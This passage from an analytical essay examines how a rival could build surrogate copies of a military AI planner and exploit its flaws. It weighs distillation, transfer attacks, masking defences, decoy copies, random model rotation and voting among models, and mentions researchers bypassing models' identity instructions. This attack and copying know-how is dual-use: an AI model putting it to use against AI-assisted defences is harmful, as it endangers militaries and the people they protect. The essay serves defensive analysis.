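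The ban remains in place. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with the company in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of it as a supply-chain risk. Michael has since ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). In November the government opposed the company's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", but his statement leaves room for other uses.

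A rival with a surrogate built on Claude would have learned from the news in February that it was going out of date. It would then have spent seven months not knowing which headquarters had already changed models. The surrogate could have been accurate for one system and useless for another. It would also have lasted longer than the official deadline suggested, partly because the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement and the military went on using what it had. (This case shows how long a replacement can take. It doesn't show that Claude was a planner, since most of the accounts describe it as sorting and summarising intelligence.)

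A planner can also change when its owner keeps the same supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Other suppliers could also update their models if the military let them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that an owner replaces its model once a year on average, at times that a rival can't predict. The probability that a surrogate is still current after t years is then

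P(t) = e^(−t),

which is 78% after three months, 61% after six months and 37% after a year. The 0.6 in the chain would be about right for a perfect copy that was six months old. A rival that spent a year on its search would lose nearly two-thirds of its chance before it began, so it might do better with a rougher search that took three months.

Stolen weights are harder to keep up to date than surrogates built on commercial models. If the planner's owner switches to a new version of ChatGPT, a thief has to break in again, while a rival that pays for access can repeat its search for weaknesses on the new version within weeks. Both would still need to learn which model had replaced the old one.

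### Which weaknesses survive a new model?

Some attacks work on models quite different from the one they were developed on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. They developed attacks on copies made with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
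| Training images and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attacker with the wrong architecture and its own training images did nearly as well as the one with an exact copy. If planners behaved this way, switching to a new model would give their owners little protection. But the researchers note that their images were very similar to one another, so the attacker's copy may have closely resembled the target. The trained attacker that beat KataGo rarely beat other, separately trained Go programs. An exploit's chance of working on a new model probably depends on how similar the two models are, and nobody seems to have measured this for planners.

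Weaknesses that come from outside the model are more likely to survive a change of model. COA-GPT's early instructions offered no command to wait, so any model that followed them would have had trouble keeping a reserve. If a planner ranks its options in a simulator where the enemy never manoeuvres, the rankings will still be bad with a new model. A new model also won't correct a database that lists tankers as available when they have no crews. If a contractor fine-tunes the new model on the old examples, its fine-tuning data will have the same gaps.

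Some of the old system's behavior may have survived in Maven's workflows if developers kept the prompts they had written for Claude and ran them on ChatGPT. Less would have survived if they rewrote everything, but outsiders can't tell which they did.

Replacing the model can also change how often a planner makes a given mistake. One contractor told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, though this is an anecdote about an older version. Such inconsistency would affect the rival's chance of success. If the feint fooled the old model nine times in ten and the new one five times in ten, that chance would fall by almost half even though the weakness had survived.

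As with unknown instructions, a rival could keep only the exploits that also worked on the likely replacements. But some of these would come from the defender's real circumstances rather than from flaws in the planner. A country with too few tankers is vulnerable whoever writes its plans, and a rival doesn't need a surrogate to exploit that.

### Officers as a filter

An exploit fails if an officer rejects the planner's recommendation, whatever the surrogate predicted. Officers are more likely to do this if they have time to think. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a retired admiral says that during the war with Iran, the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that the next strike could follow in under four hours. He adds that a human is still in the loop. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so if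 ten teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. The real number of teams isn't public.

These figures show that reviewers were under time pressure, but not that they approved bad recommendations. A source told CBS News that people still ran the targeting process, and Anthropic's terms required humans to make any decisions on military targets. Plans to move a reserve also come up for approval much less often than targets do, and they probably get more attention from senior officers.

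To use some more invented numbers, if officers with an hour to spare reject the mistaken recommendation 60% of the time, the feint works 8% of the time. If they have five minutes and reject it 20% of the time, it works 16% of the time. An attacker could try to leave them less time by staging the feint during a wave of other attacks, so that the staff had several urgent decisions to make at once.

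Officers would probably catch strange mistakes more easily than plausible ones. They would reject a recommendation to send tanks into the sea, but might accept one to move a reserve towards an apparent landing, since a competent officer might have suggested that anyway. The rival could show the surrogate's recommendations to its own officers and keep only the exploits where most of them would approve the mistake. Its officers might judge differently from the defender's, but the screening would at least remove the absurd cases.

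The design of the planner may also weaken the filter. Probasco and colleagues worry about systems that do many different jobs and talk to their users in ordinary language, because people may come to treat them as companions and rely on them for tasks they haven't been tested on. They also note that operators can't always tell when an AI system's performance has got worse. Officers who have watched a planner fail in exercises should know when to doubt it, but they won't have seen a mistake that appears only under wartime conditions.

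### After the first use

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on an AI system can be used only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing new software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. They can't estimate how long it takes to discover the attack, which depends on luck and how often people check the system.

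A defender whose planner had been exploited would soon know that it had lost a battle, but might not know why. If its reserve had gone to the wrong place, the cause could have been poor intelligence, a commander's bad decision or a clever enemy. Investigators might not suspect the planner until it had happened twice. A defender that kept records of each recommendation and the inputs behind it could find the cause much faster.

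The repair may also be too narrow, like the ones KataGo's developers tried against the ring. A rival could prepare variations of its feint in advance, but the defender could respond to the first loss by having officers check every recommendation about the reserve, or by switching the planner off. Switching it off would stop the exploit immediately, but the staff would have to run the war without a tool they relied on, and the rival might count that as a success.

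A rival might therefore collect several exploits and use them close together. If it had five, each with the probabilities in the chain, and every step were independent, at least one would work 54% of the time. But if the 0.6 is the chance that the owner hasn't changed the model, a new model would remove all five at once. The probability that at least one works is then

0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)⁵] ≈ 0.45,

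and no number of extra exploits could raise it above 0.6. Even 0.45 is generous, since a simulator that is wrong about one exploit may well be wrong about the others.

An exploit can be used only once, so a rival has reason to save it for an important moment, but it may stop working if the rival waits too long. The rival can't test it on the real planner without risking discovery, so it will have to rely on the exploit without knowing whether it still works. A defending country doesn't choose when a war starts, and its exploits may have expired by then. An aggressor does choose, and could use a public deadline for replacing a model, like the one in the Pentagon's memo, to estimate roughly how long it had. Starting a war for a one-in-seven chance of getting the enemy to put its reserve in the wrong place would be reckless, but a government that had already decided to attack might do so earlier,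 while the exploit was still likely to work.

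## What would have to be kept secret besides the weights?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short piece of information that determines how it scrambles a message. Another is that users should be able to change the key whenever they like. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies had to protect, and codebooks were easy to lose on a battlefield. An army that lost a key could agree on another, which was easier than writing and distributing a new codebook.

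A planner's weights are large and slow to replace, which makes them more like a codebook than a key. An owner following Kerckhoffs's principle would assume that its rival already had the weights and would look for something smaller to keep secret.

### What could serve as a key?

Besides the weights, the secret that comes closest to protecting the planner is its random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The owner can use a new seed for every decision, and in the convoy game a rival gains nothing from knowing the odds of each choice if it doesn't know which one was drawn. But a secret seed protects only the choices that the planner randomises. If the planner sends its reserve to the wrong place whatever the seed, changing the seed won't hide that mistake.

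Current intelligence also changes constantly, without any effort by the owner. A rival that doesn't know how many tankers can fly tonight can't be sure that an exploit based on a tanker shortage will work. However, nobody picks the number of tankers at random, so the rival can make a good guess. The rival also supplies much of the other intelligence itself by moving its own forces.

The commander's priorities, such as how many days of delay a ship is worth, could serve as a secret key if the commander changed them often. They would protect less than a cipher's key does, because a surrogate with the wrong priorities still makes mostly correct predictions, while decrypting with the wrong key produces gibberish. Suppose there are five equally likely settings and the rival doesn't know which is in use. If its feint fools the surrogate under four of them, not knowing the setting reduces the rival's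 chance of success by only a fifth.

The owner could also choose a different model each day, but with three approved models the rival would have only three to test. Modern cipher keys, by comparison, commonly have 2¹²⁸ or more possible values.

Cryptographers can publish a good cipher because years of attacks have found no practical weakness in it. A planner's weaknesses are in its weights, instructions and simulator, which are the parts that Kerckhoffs would let the enemy have. Its owner therefore has to keep more than a key secret, at least until planners are much more reliable.

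### Which secrets would help a rival most?

Nobody seems to have measured how much each part of a military planner would improve a surrogate, so the order below is a judgement.

| Secret | Value to a rival | Can the owner keep it? | Can the owner replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Very high | Fairly well, if few people have access | No |
| Standing instructions | High | Poorly, since they are short and easy to copy | Within days |
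| Fine-tuning data | High, if the rival has the base model | Fairly well | Slowly |
| Base-model identity | Fairly high | Hardly at all | Within months, by changing models |
| Exercise records | Moderate | Poorly, since many people take part | No |
| Doctrine | Low | Much of it is already public | Over years |

Besides the weights, the first thing to keep secret is the decision logs, because they contain the planner's real mistakes. An outside observer might never see a situation that comes up once in 100 runs, but a log of 10,000 test runs would contain about 100 examples of it. If the log also records whether officers accepted each recommendation, a rival who obtains it can learn how well they catch the planner's mistakes. The owner can't undo a leak, but it can make the leaked log less useful by changing the planner.

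The standing instructions are most like a key, because the owner can rewrite them in an afternoon and test them within days. But rewriting them helps only if it changes the mistakes that a rival would exploit. Fine-tuning data is harder to replace. If it leaked, a rival with the right base model could train its own version of the planner. The rival could also see which situations the training left out, which are a good place to look for exploits.

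Exercise records are less useful to a rival than logs because they mix the planner's decisions with the exercise script and the staff's judgement. Doctrine is the least useful, although it might help explain an otherwise puzzling recommendation.

### What contracts and publications already reveal

It would be useful to hide which base model the planner uses, but China and the United States have both already revealed a good deal. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) links to a summary of a WIRED article about interest among US forces and defence contractors in OpenAI's open-weight models.

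Academic papers can reveal even more. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of openly available Chinese papers, some of which name the authors' military units, the models they used and the purpose of the work. Cheung thinks one group of authors may belong to the Rocket Force, because their unit's cover number begins with 96, as do those of all the force's units. But publication usually takes one to two years, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. They are more useful for learning what an institution tends to use than what it uses now.

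A model's own answers can also reveal its origins. Cheung describes a test in which researchers bypassed Chinese models' usual instructions about their identity. Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Such answers aren't proof, because a model can pick up another model's name from text on the web. Still, a rival that captured a machine running the planner could try the same test.

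Even if the owner hid its base model, a rival could build a stand-in from other models. According to Cheung, researchers from two Chinese military universities and an undisclosed military unit distilled several models into a stand-in for one whose workings they couldn't see, and then built tools to attack it. Building a surrogate planner takes the same basic approach, although nothing in Cheung's account suggests that the target was a planner.

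### Masking a planner's answers

The owner could also try to make the planner's answers less useful for training a copy. This would matter if a rival could query the planner, for example through an insider's account or a captured machine, or if the rival was distilling the commercial model the planner is built on.

Chinese military researchers are working on such defences, Military Times reports. In *Reversed Maximization Learning* (January 2026), Zhang, Li and Pan of the army's engineering university in Nanjing describe a method for protecting image classifiers. A classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers can show, for example, that a particular cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. A copier can learn from this even without the original training images, by making up its own, which is called data-free distillation. The method trains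 the classifier to remove the differences among the wrong answers while keeping the right answer's lead. The researchers report that this disrupted copying on two standard sets of images and preserved the classifier's performance.

Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 0.70 to sending its reserve north, 0.20 to holding it back, 0.09 to sending it south and 0.01 to withdrawing it. After masking, the figures would be 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The rival could no longer see that holding the reserve back ranked second, or how close that option came to being recommended. But the rival would still see the recommendation to go north, which is what an exploit mainly depends on. The owner can't mask the recommendation because its own officers need it.

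Researchers are trying similar methods on language models. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's raw scores for each possible next word so that they reveal as little as possible beyond the answer itself. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that a different kind of masking, which hides what a single answer would reveal about its input, doesn't directly stop someone from copying the whole model by collecting many answers.

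Tests of simpler defences have been discouraging for model owners. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of three kinds of defence by training copies on 10,000 answers from a language model and scoring each copy on mathematics, coding and conversation. Only one of the 27 results showed a substantial effect. When the original gave answers without its reasoning, the copy scored 31.4% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% without a defence. Rewording the answers had almost no effect. Replacing 30% of them with plausible wrong ones made the copy slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or coding.

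The defence that worked, hiding the reasoning, would make officers less likely to notice when a planner's recommendation is wrong. Planting wrong answers would be worse, since even a rate of 5% would give the owner's own staff one bad plan in 20. Jiang measured the copies' skill rather than how closely they matched the original. Wrong answers might make a copy unreliable for finding the original's weaknesses even if they left its skill intact, but nobody seems to have tested this on planners.

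Some defences have also failed against slightly better attackers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined a method that steers a model towards words that are bad for training a copy. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these made the copies significantly more accurate without asking the model any more questions. Yang and Ye, in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, found a way to copy "nasty teachers", models that other researchers had trained to resist copying. An owner that trusted an untested defence might guard its planner less carefully in other ways.

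### Hiding goals in behaviour

A rival that only watches operations never sees the planner's probabilities, so masking them doesn't help against it. The owner would have to change what its forces do.

*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes how an enemy could infer the goals of a radar that adjusts its own settings to track targets as well as its resources allow. An enemy aircraft can manoeuvre in different ways, record how the radar responds, and calculate every set of goals that would explain the responses. Economists use the same mathematics to infer a shopper's preferences from what they buy at different prices. If the radar always responds as well as it can, its true goals fit the record well, and the enemy can be fairly confident about them.

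The radar therefore chooses slightly worse responses, so that its true goals only just fit the record. A computer searches for the responses that do this with the smallest total loss of performance. If the enemy's measurements are noisy, the radar instead tries to make the enemy conclude that it isn't pursuing a consistent goal, while keeping its loss within a fixed limit. Pattanayak and colleagues report that small losses largely hid the radar's strategy in their numerical examples.

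A planner could do something similar with convoys. Take the earlier example of the two routes, with weight w on ship losses and 1 − w on days at sea. Suppose that w is really 0.7 and that the minefield has lengthened the southern route to six days. The south then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, and the north scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Lower is better, so the planner should go south. If it goes north instead, it does 0.8 worse by its own measure, but a rival will conclude that w is below 0.5 and that the planner cares more about time than it really does. If only one convoy in ten sails under these conditions, the average cost of the deception is 0.08 per convoy. (The owner might still find it hard to justify the extra ships lost.)

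The radar's method assumes that the enemy doesn't suspect masking. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), an earlier paper on the same idea, left the case of a suspicious enemy for future work. The method also requires rough knowledge of how the enemy draws its conclusions, which a planner's owner might not have.

More importantly, this method hides goals rather than mistakes. The owner would have to know that the planner commits the reserve too early before it could stop its forces from revealing this, and by then it would usually do better to fix the planner.

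### Misleading a rival that learns

The owner might gain more by teaching the rival something false. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. A burglar gains 3 from robbing A and 1 from robbing B, and the guard's employer loses 1 either way. If the guard is at the target the burglar chooses, neither side gains or loses. The employer doesn't know what the burglar wants, so it tries different guard schedules and watches how the burglar responds.

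If the burglar behaves honestly, the employer learns to guard A three-quarters of the time. The burglar then gains 0.75 on average, and the employer loses 0.25. But if the burglar acts as though A were worth only 1, the employer guards each target half the time. The burglar robs A and gains 1.5 on average, while the employer's loss doubles to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, the burglar can always do best by leading the employer back to its maximin strategy, the safest schedule for someone who knows nothing about the burglar. The employer could have calculated that schedule without watching anything. A planner's owner would be in the burglar's position and the rival in the employer's, so the rival might spend years recording exercises and end up no better informed than when it started.

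*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a deceiver can always efficiently calculate the best false preferences to display, or at least come very close to them. There is no limit to how many times larger its payoff can be than if it behaved honestly. But the deceiver needs to know what the learner wants, and some possible set of preferences has to explain its responses, or the learner might become suspicious.

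A learner that expects to be deceived can also counter the deception. In the guard example, the employer could protect B 49% of the time instead of 50%. A burglar who still claims that both targets are worth the same now has to rob B to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 0.5, less than they would get by being honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) finds that careful policies can reduce the learner's losses in a wider range of games, but that the best policy is very hard to compute.

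These results assume that the deceiver never stops pretending. A planner's owner would probably want to mislead its rival in peacetime and stop when war came, which could work even better. However, its forces would have spent years practising the wrong response. The feigned decisions would also enter the planner's logs, and a contractor that later fine-tuned the planner on those logs might train it to make those decisions for real.

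### Rotating models

An owner can make a surrogate go out of date sooner by replacing the model on purpose. If it does this every three months on average instead of once a year, the chance that a six-month-old surrogate is still current falls from 61% to

e^(−4 × 0.5) = e^(−2) ≈ 14%.

But if certifying each replacement takes 12 to 18 months, as one contractor estimated when the Pentagon dropped Claude, the owner would need four to six new models going through certification at any time. Officers would also have only about three months to learn how each model behaves before it was replaced. Many might trust all the models equally or ignore them.

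Rotating among a few approved models would be much cheaper. The owner should assume that the rival will learn roughly how often each model is used. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), which studies computer systems that keep changing their configuration, makes the same assumption about attackers. But old exploits become useful again whenever an old model returns, and each supplier gives a thief another place to break in.

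### Planting false copies

An owner could leave a false copy of the planner for a thief to find, instead of trying to keep every thief out. This could work even if the thief only suspected that false copies existed. With the previous section's invented numbers, the rival gained an average of 4.4 points from the feint. If the rival's copy has a one-in-three chance of being false, and exploits found on a false copy never work, the feint's chance of success falls from 14.4% to 9.6%, and the rival loses an average of 0.4 points by trying it.

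Some research covers models that mislead people who copy them. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* studies models trained so that their skills don't carry over to other kinds of data. These models misled copiers who lacked the original data and had to generate their own, but the paper also offers copiers a way around the problem.

AI companies already use simple decoys. Libon and colleagues describe how leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed that the company's system could quietly insert descriptions of nonexistent tools as a defence against distillation. The leak shows the weakness of this approach, which is that the owner has to keep the decoys secret too.

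To fool a careful thief, a false planner would have to match the real one's public behaviour and any logs the thief already had. It would be easiest to build by changing a few things in the real planner, but it would then contain most of the real planner's mistakes. If the thief later got hold of the real one, they could compare the two and see which behaviour the owner most wanted to hide.

A false copy with an attractive weakness, such as a reserve that always goes north, could help cause the attack that the owner is trying to prevent. The owner might plan to ambush whoever tried to exploit the weakness, but a rival that had been unsure whether to start a war might decide that it could win one.

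### What secrecy costs

Outsiders could find KataGo's ring weakness because the program was public. Nobody outside the owner's circle could test a secret planner like that. The owner can hire its own red team, but a small group with clearances may share the developers' assumptions, and the department that commissioned the planner may not welcome bad news about it. Making a program public doesn't guarantee that its weaknesses will be found quickly either, since KataGo's ring weakness went unexploited for years.

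Allies also make secrecy harder, because an allied headquarters that fights alongside the planner's owner needs to know what the planner is likely to recommend, and preferably where it tends to go wrong. Every organisation that learns this can leak it. If each has a 2% chance of doing so each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with ten organisations and 45% with 30.

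Secrecy also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. After a failed operation or a mistaken strike, investigators would want to see what the planner recommended, what information it had and who approved the plan. All of this is in the decision log, which the owner has the most reason to protect. A government could give a few cleared investigators access, but the public would have to trust their findings.

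Secrecy may also harm the owner's officers. If they aren't allowed to know that the planner's simulator assumes a stationary enemy, for example, they won't know when to distrust its advice. If a rival found an exploit anyway, some of the secrecy meant to prevent that would make the exploit more likely to work.

One objection to all these measures is that they hide the planner's flaws without fixing them. The circumstances that trigger a flaw could arise by accident in a war, or an enemy could stumble on them with an ordinary feint. With the earlier invented numbers, an ordinary feint worked 10% of the time and one based on a copy about 14%, so perfect secrecy would reduce the rival's chance of success by less than a third. If both feints relied on the same mistake, fixing it would defeat both.

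An owner can fix only the mistakes it knows about, and fixing them takes time. If it will replace the planner in a year, it doesn't need to keep the planner's secrets for 20. Secrecy is probably most valuable between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, when the owner knows exactly what a rival would be looking for. KataGo's developers learned that a flaw can remain long after a repair first passes a test.

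## Would several models or random choices protect a planner?

An owner that can't keep its planner secret could try to make a rival's copy less useful. It could run several planners on each question and follow the majority, or pick one of them at random for each decision. It could also keep a single planner, have it identify several good plans, and choose one of those at random.

A rival has to fool two planners to defeat a vote among three. If the owner instead picks one of the three at random, a copy of one planner helps the rival some of the time, and copies of all three might reveal an exploit that works whichever one the owner picks. If a single planner chooses randomly among its plans, a copy reveals the probability of each plan, but the rival would also need the random numbers to predict the choice. If the planner wrongly counts a bad plan as a good one, the copy will still show that.

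### Drawing a planner at random

Suppose the owner has k planners, each equally likely to make the next decision. A rival has copied one and found an exploit that works on it with probability s. On each of the others the exploit works with probability st, where t is the relative transfer. The owner draws the copied planner with probability 1/k and a different one with probability 1 − 1/k, so the exploit's overall chance of success is

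s[1/k + (1 − 1/k)t].

With four planners and an s of 0.9, this is 43% if t is 0.3 and 26% if t is 0.05. The KataGo attacker managed roughly the lower value of t against other Go programs.

| Number of planners | Success at t = 0.05 | Success at t = 0.3 | Success at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 47% | 59% | 81% |
| 4 | 26% | 43% | 77% |
| 10 | 13% | 33% | 74% |
| No limit | 4.5% | 27% | 72% |

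Adding planners can't lower the exploit's chance of success below s times t, its chance against a planner the rival has never seen. If t is 0.8, ten planners are hardly better than two. The owner therefore gains more from planners that make different mistakes than from having many planners.

The formula no longer applies if the rival copies all the planners, because it can then choose exploits that transfer unusually well. Suppose t is 0.05 because one exploit in 20 carries over completely to any given planner and the rest fail. If the rival finds 20,000 exploits on the first planner, about 1,000 will also work on the second, about 50 of those will work on the third, and two or three will work on all four. The rival needs only one of these, which will work 90% of the time whichever planner the owner draws. If the planners share some weaknesses, the rival will need to find far fewer exploits.

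Researchers have proposed random draws as a defence for image classifiers. *MTDeep* (2017) picks one of several networks for each picture, with probabilities set by a game between the system and its users, some of whom may be attackers. It tries to improve security with little loss of accuracy. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a scheme with only three to six known models protects its owner only because the attacker does not know which one is running, and that a single input might mislead them all. It instead uses an ensemble of models that the system generates locally. A planner's owner could similarly fine-tune new versions in secret shortly before a war, though these versions would share a base model.

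Theory also supports randomising. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one against an attacker. On a standard set of small images, their method kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack adapted to the defence, compared with 42% for a classifier trained on adversarial examples.

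### Taking a vote

Voting protects better than a random draw if the rival has copied only one planner, and worse if it has copied most of them. The table assumes that there are three planners, that s is 0.9, and that the chances of fooling each planner are independent. A rival with two copies uses an exploit that works on both.

| Planners copied | Vote, t = 0.05 | Random draw, t = 0.05 | Vote, t = 0.3 | Random draw, t = 0.3 |
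|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 8% | 33% | 43% | 48% |
| Two of three | 82% | 62% | 86% | 69% |

If three planners decide by majority vote, a rival that has copied only one of them needs its exploit to also fool a planner it hasn't seen. A rival that has copied two can usually control the result. If one planner were instead chosen at random each time, the third would still make the decision one time in three.

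Voting also works only if a program can compare the answers. Three planners can vote on whether to commit the reserve, but they will rarely write the same ten-page plan. An owner could have them vote on the main choices and let one planner write the rest, but an exploit aimed at the details would then need to work against only that planner.

Disagreement between planners could be more useful than their vote. When two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could still fly and land safely. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Officers could look more carefully at a decision when their planners disagree. But an army under attack has no option quite as safe as stopping a train, since waiting can be as damaging as choosing badly. A rival might also provoke disagreements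 to slow the staff down.

Voting can also make a randomised system predictable again. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) notes that people want critical decisions to be repeatable, with the same input always producing the same answer. It therefore draws several random seeds in advance, runs the model with each, and takes the majority answer. With enough seeds, the result is likely to be almost as hard to fool as the randomised model. That could help a planner that makes a certain mistake on only a minority of its runs. It would hurt in the convoy game, where the best planner goes north one time in three. The majority answer would nearly always be south, so the attacker could ambush the south and take 5 per convoy instead of 3.33.

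### Do separate programs fail separately?

Voting works best if different systems fail on different inputs. If three planners each made a mistake 10% of the time, independently, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Engineers hoped for the same independence in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used.

Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million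 more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures weren't limited to programs by students at one university, and about half of the faults involved more than one program.

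Some of the mistakes were easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student remembered only one of these values. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people get the same parts wrong. Ordinary testing may also remove the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones.

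The programs in the experiment were a few hundred lines long, much simpler than a military planner, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs, and that voting can still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the programs failed independently. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misrepresenting it.

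Shared failures matter more when a rival is looking for them. In the experiment, they occurred about once in 800 tests, which might be tolerable if the inputs arrived by chance. But a rival with copies of several planners could test them on a million situations in advance and prepare only the ones in which a majority of the planners failed.

The method may become more common. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost was a major obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one, but that people have begun experimenting again now that language models can write programs cheaply. An owner could use language models to write several versions of its planner's simulator, but if the same model wrote them all, they might well have the same gaps.

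### How different are language models?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

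Buying from different suppliers would help less than an owner might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other models in the first set, and about seven points more often in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. An owner that picked the four best models might therefore get four with many of the same weaknesses.

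Two models can also be almost identical without any public sign of it. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An owner that built planners on both would get little more variety than from one.

Agreement on wrong answers isn't the same as t, because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also simulates a job market, which comes a little closer. Each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would get no interview at all. When each employer used a language model drawn at random, about 20% got none. (Some of them may really have suited the job less well, so shared errors aren't the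 only cause.)

A recent test of voting among language models was also disappointing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote.

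Planners write plans rather than choose from a list, so similarity in open-ended answers is also relevant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with many possible good answers and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, each of 25 models wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most called time either a river or a weaver. They warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

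In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think this evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own set of metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river, but the rest were quite varied.

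They also found that changing the prompt was a reliable way to make answers more varied. So an owner could get a wider range of plans by telling its planner to look for unusual ones, without buying another model. But two plans that look different can still be based on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the northern landing is real.

### Does building planners differently stop exploits from transferring?

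Attacks usually transfer less well between models of different kinds, at least for image classifiers. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues trained 72 models to tell cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, or men from women. The models differed in architecture, in whether their training pictures came from Bing or Google, and in how many pictures of each category the training set contained. Across nearly 13,000 tests, all three differences weakened attacks. Most attacks were almost useless against a different architecture, although one designed to transfer did better. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also reports that some markedly different architectures significantly reduce transfer.

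Different training data is a less dependable protection. Richards and Forsythe (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how much training data the attacker and the victim shared. Less overlap didn't reduce the attacker's success as one would expect, and the pattern varied between datasets. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences even between attacks made on two copies that differed only in their random starting weights. A rival could therefore get a different t by retraining its surrogate.

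Attacks can also transfer at high rates. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of software that looks for intruders in network traffic, the three strongest attacks had median success rates of 82% to 88% across several models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks developed on image models trained to resist attacks work better against other models. If an owner trained all its planners this way, a rival that copied one might find exploits that worked better on the rest.

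None of these studies involved planners, but an owner could measure t for its own planners by having a red team search for exploits on one and then try them on the others. This would probably underestimate t, because a rival with several surrogates would keep the exploits that transferred best.

### Random schedules at Los Angeles airport

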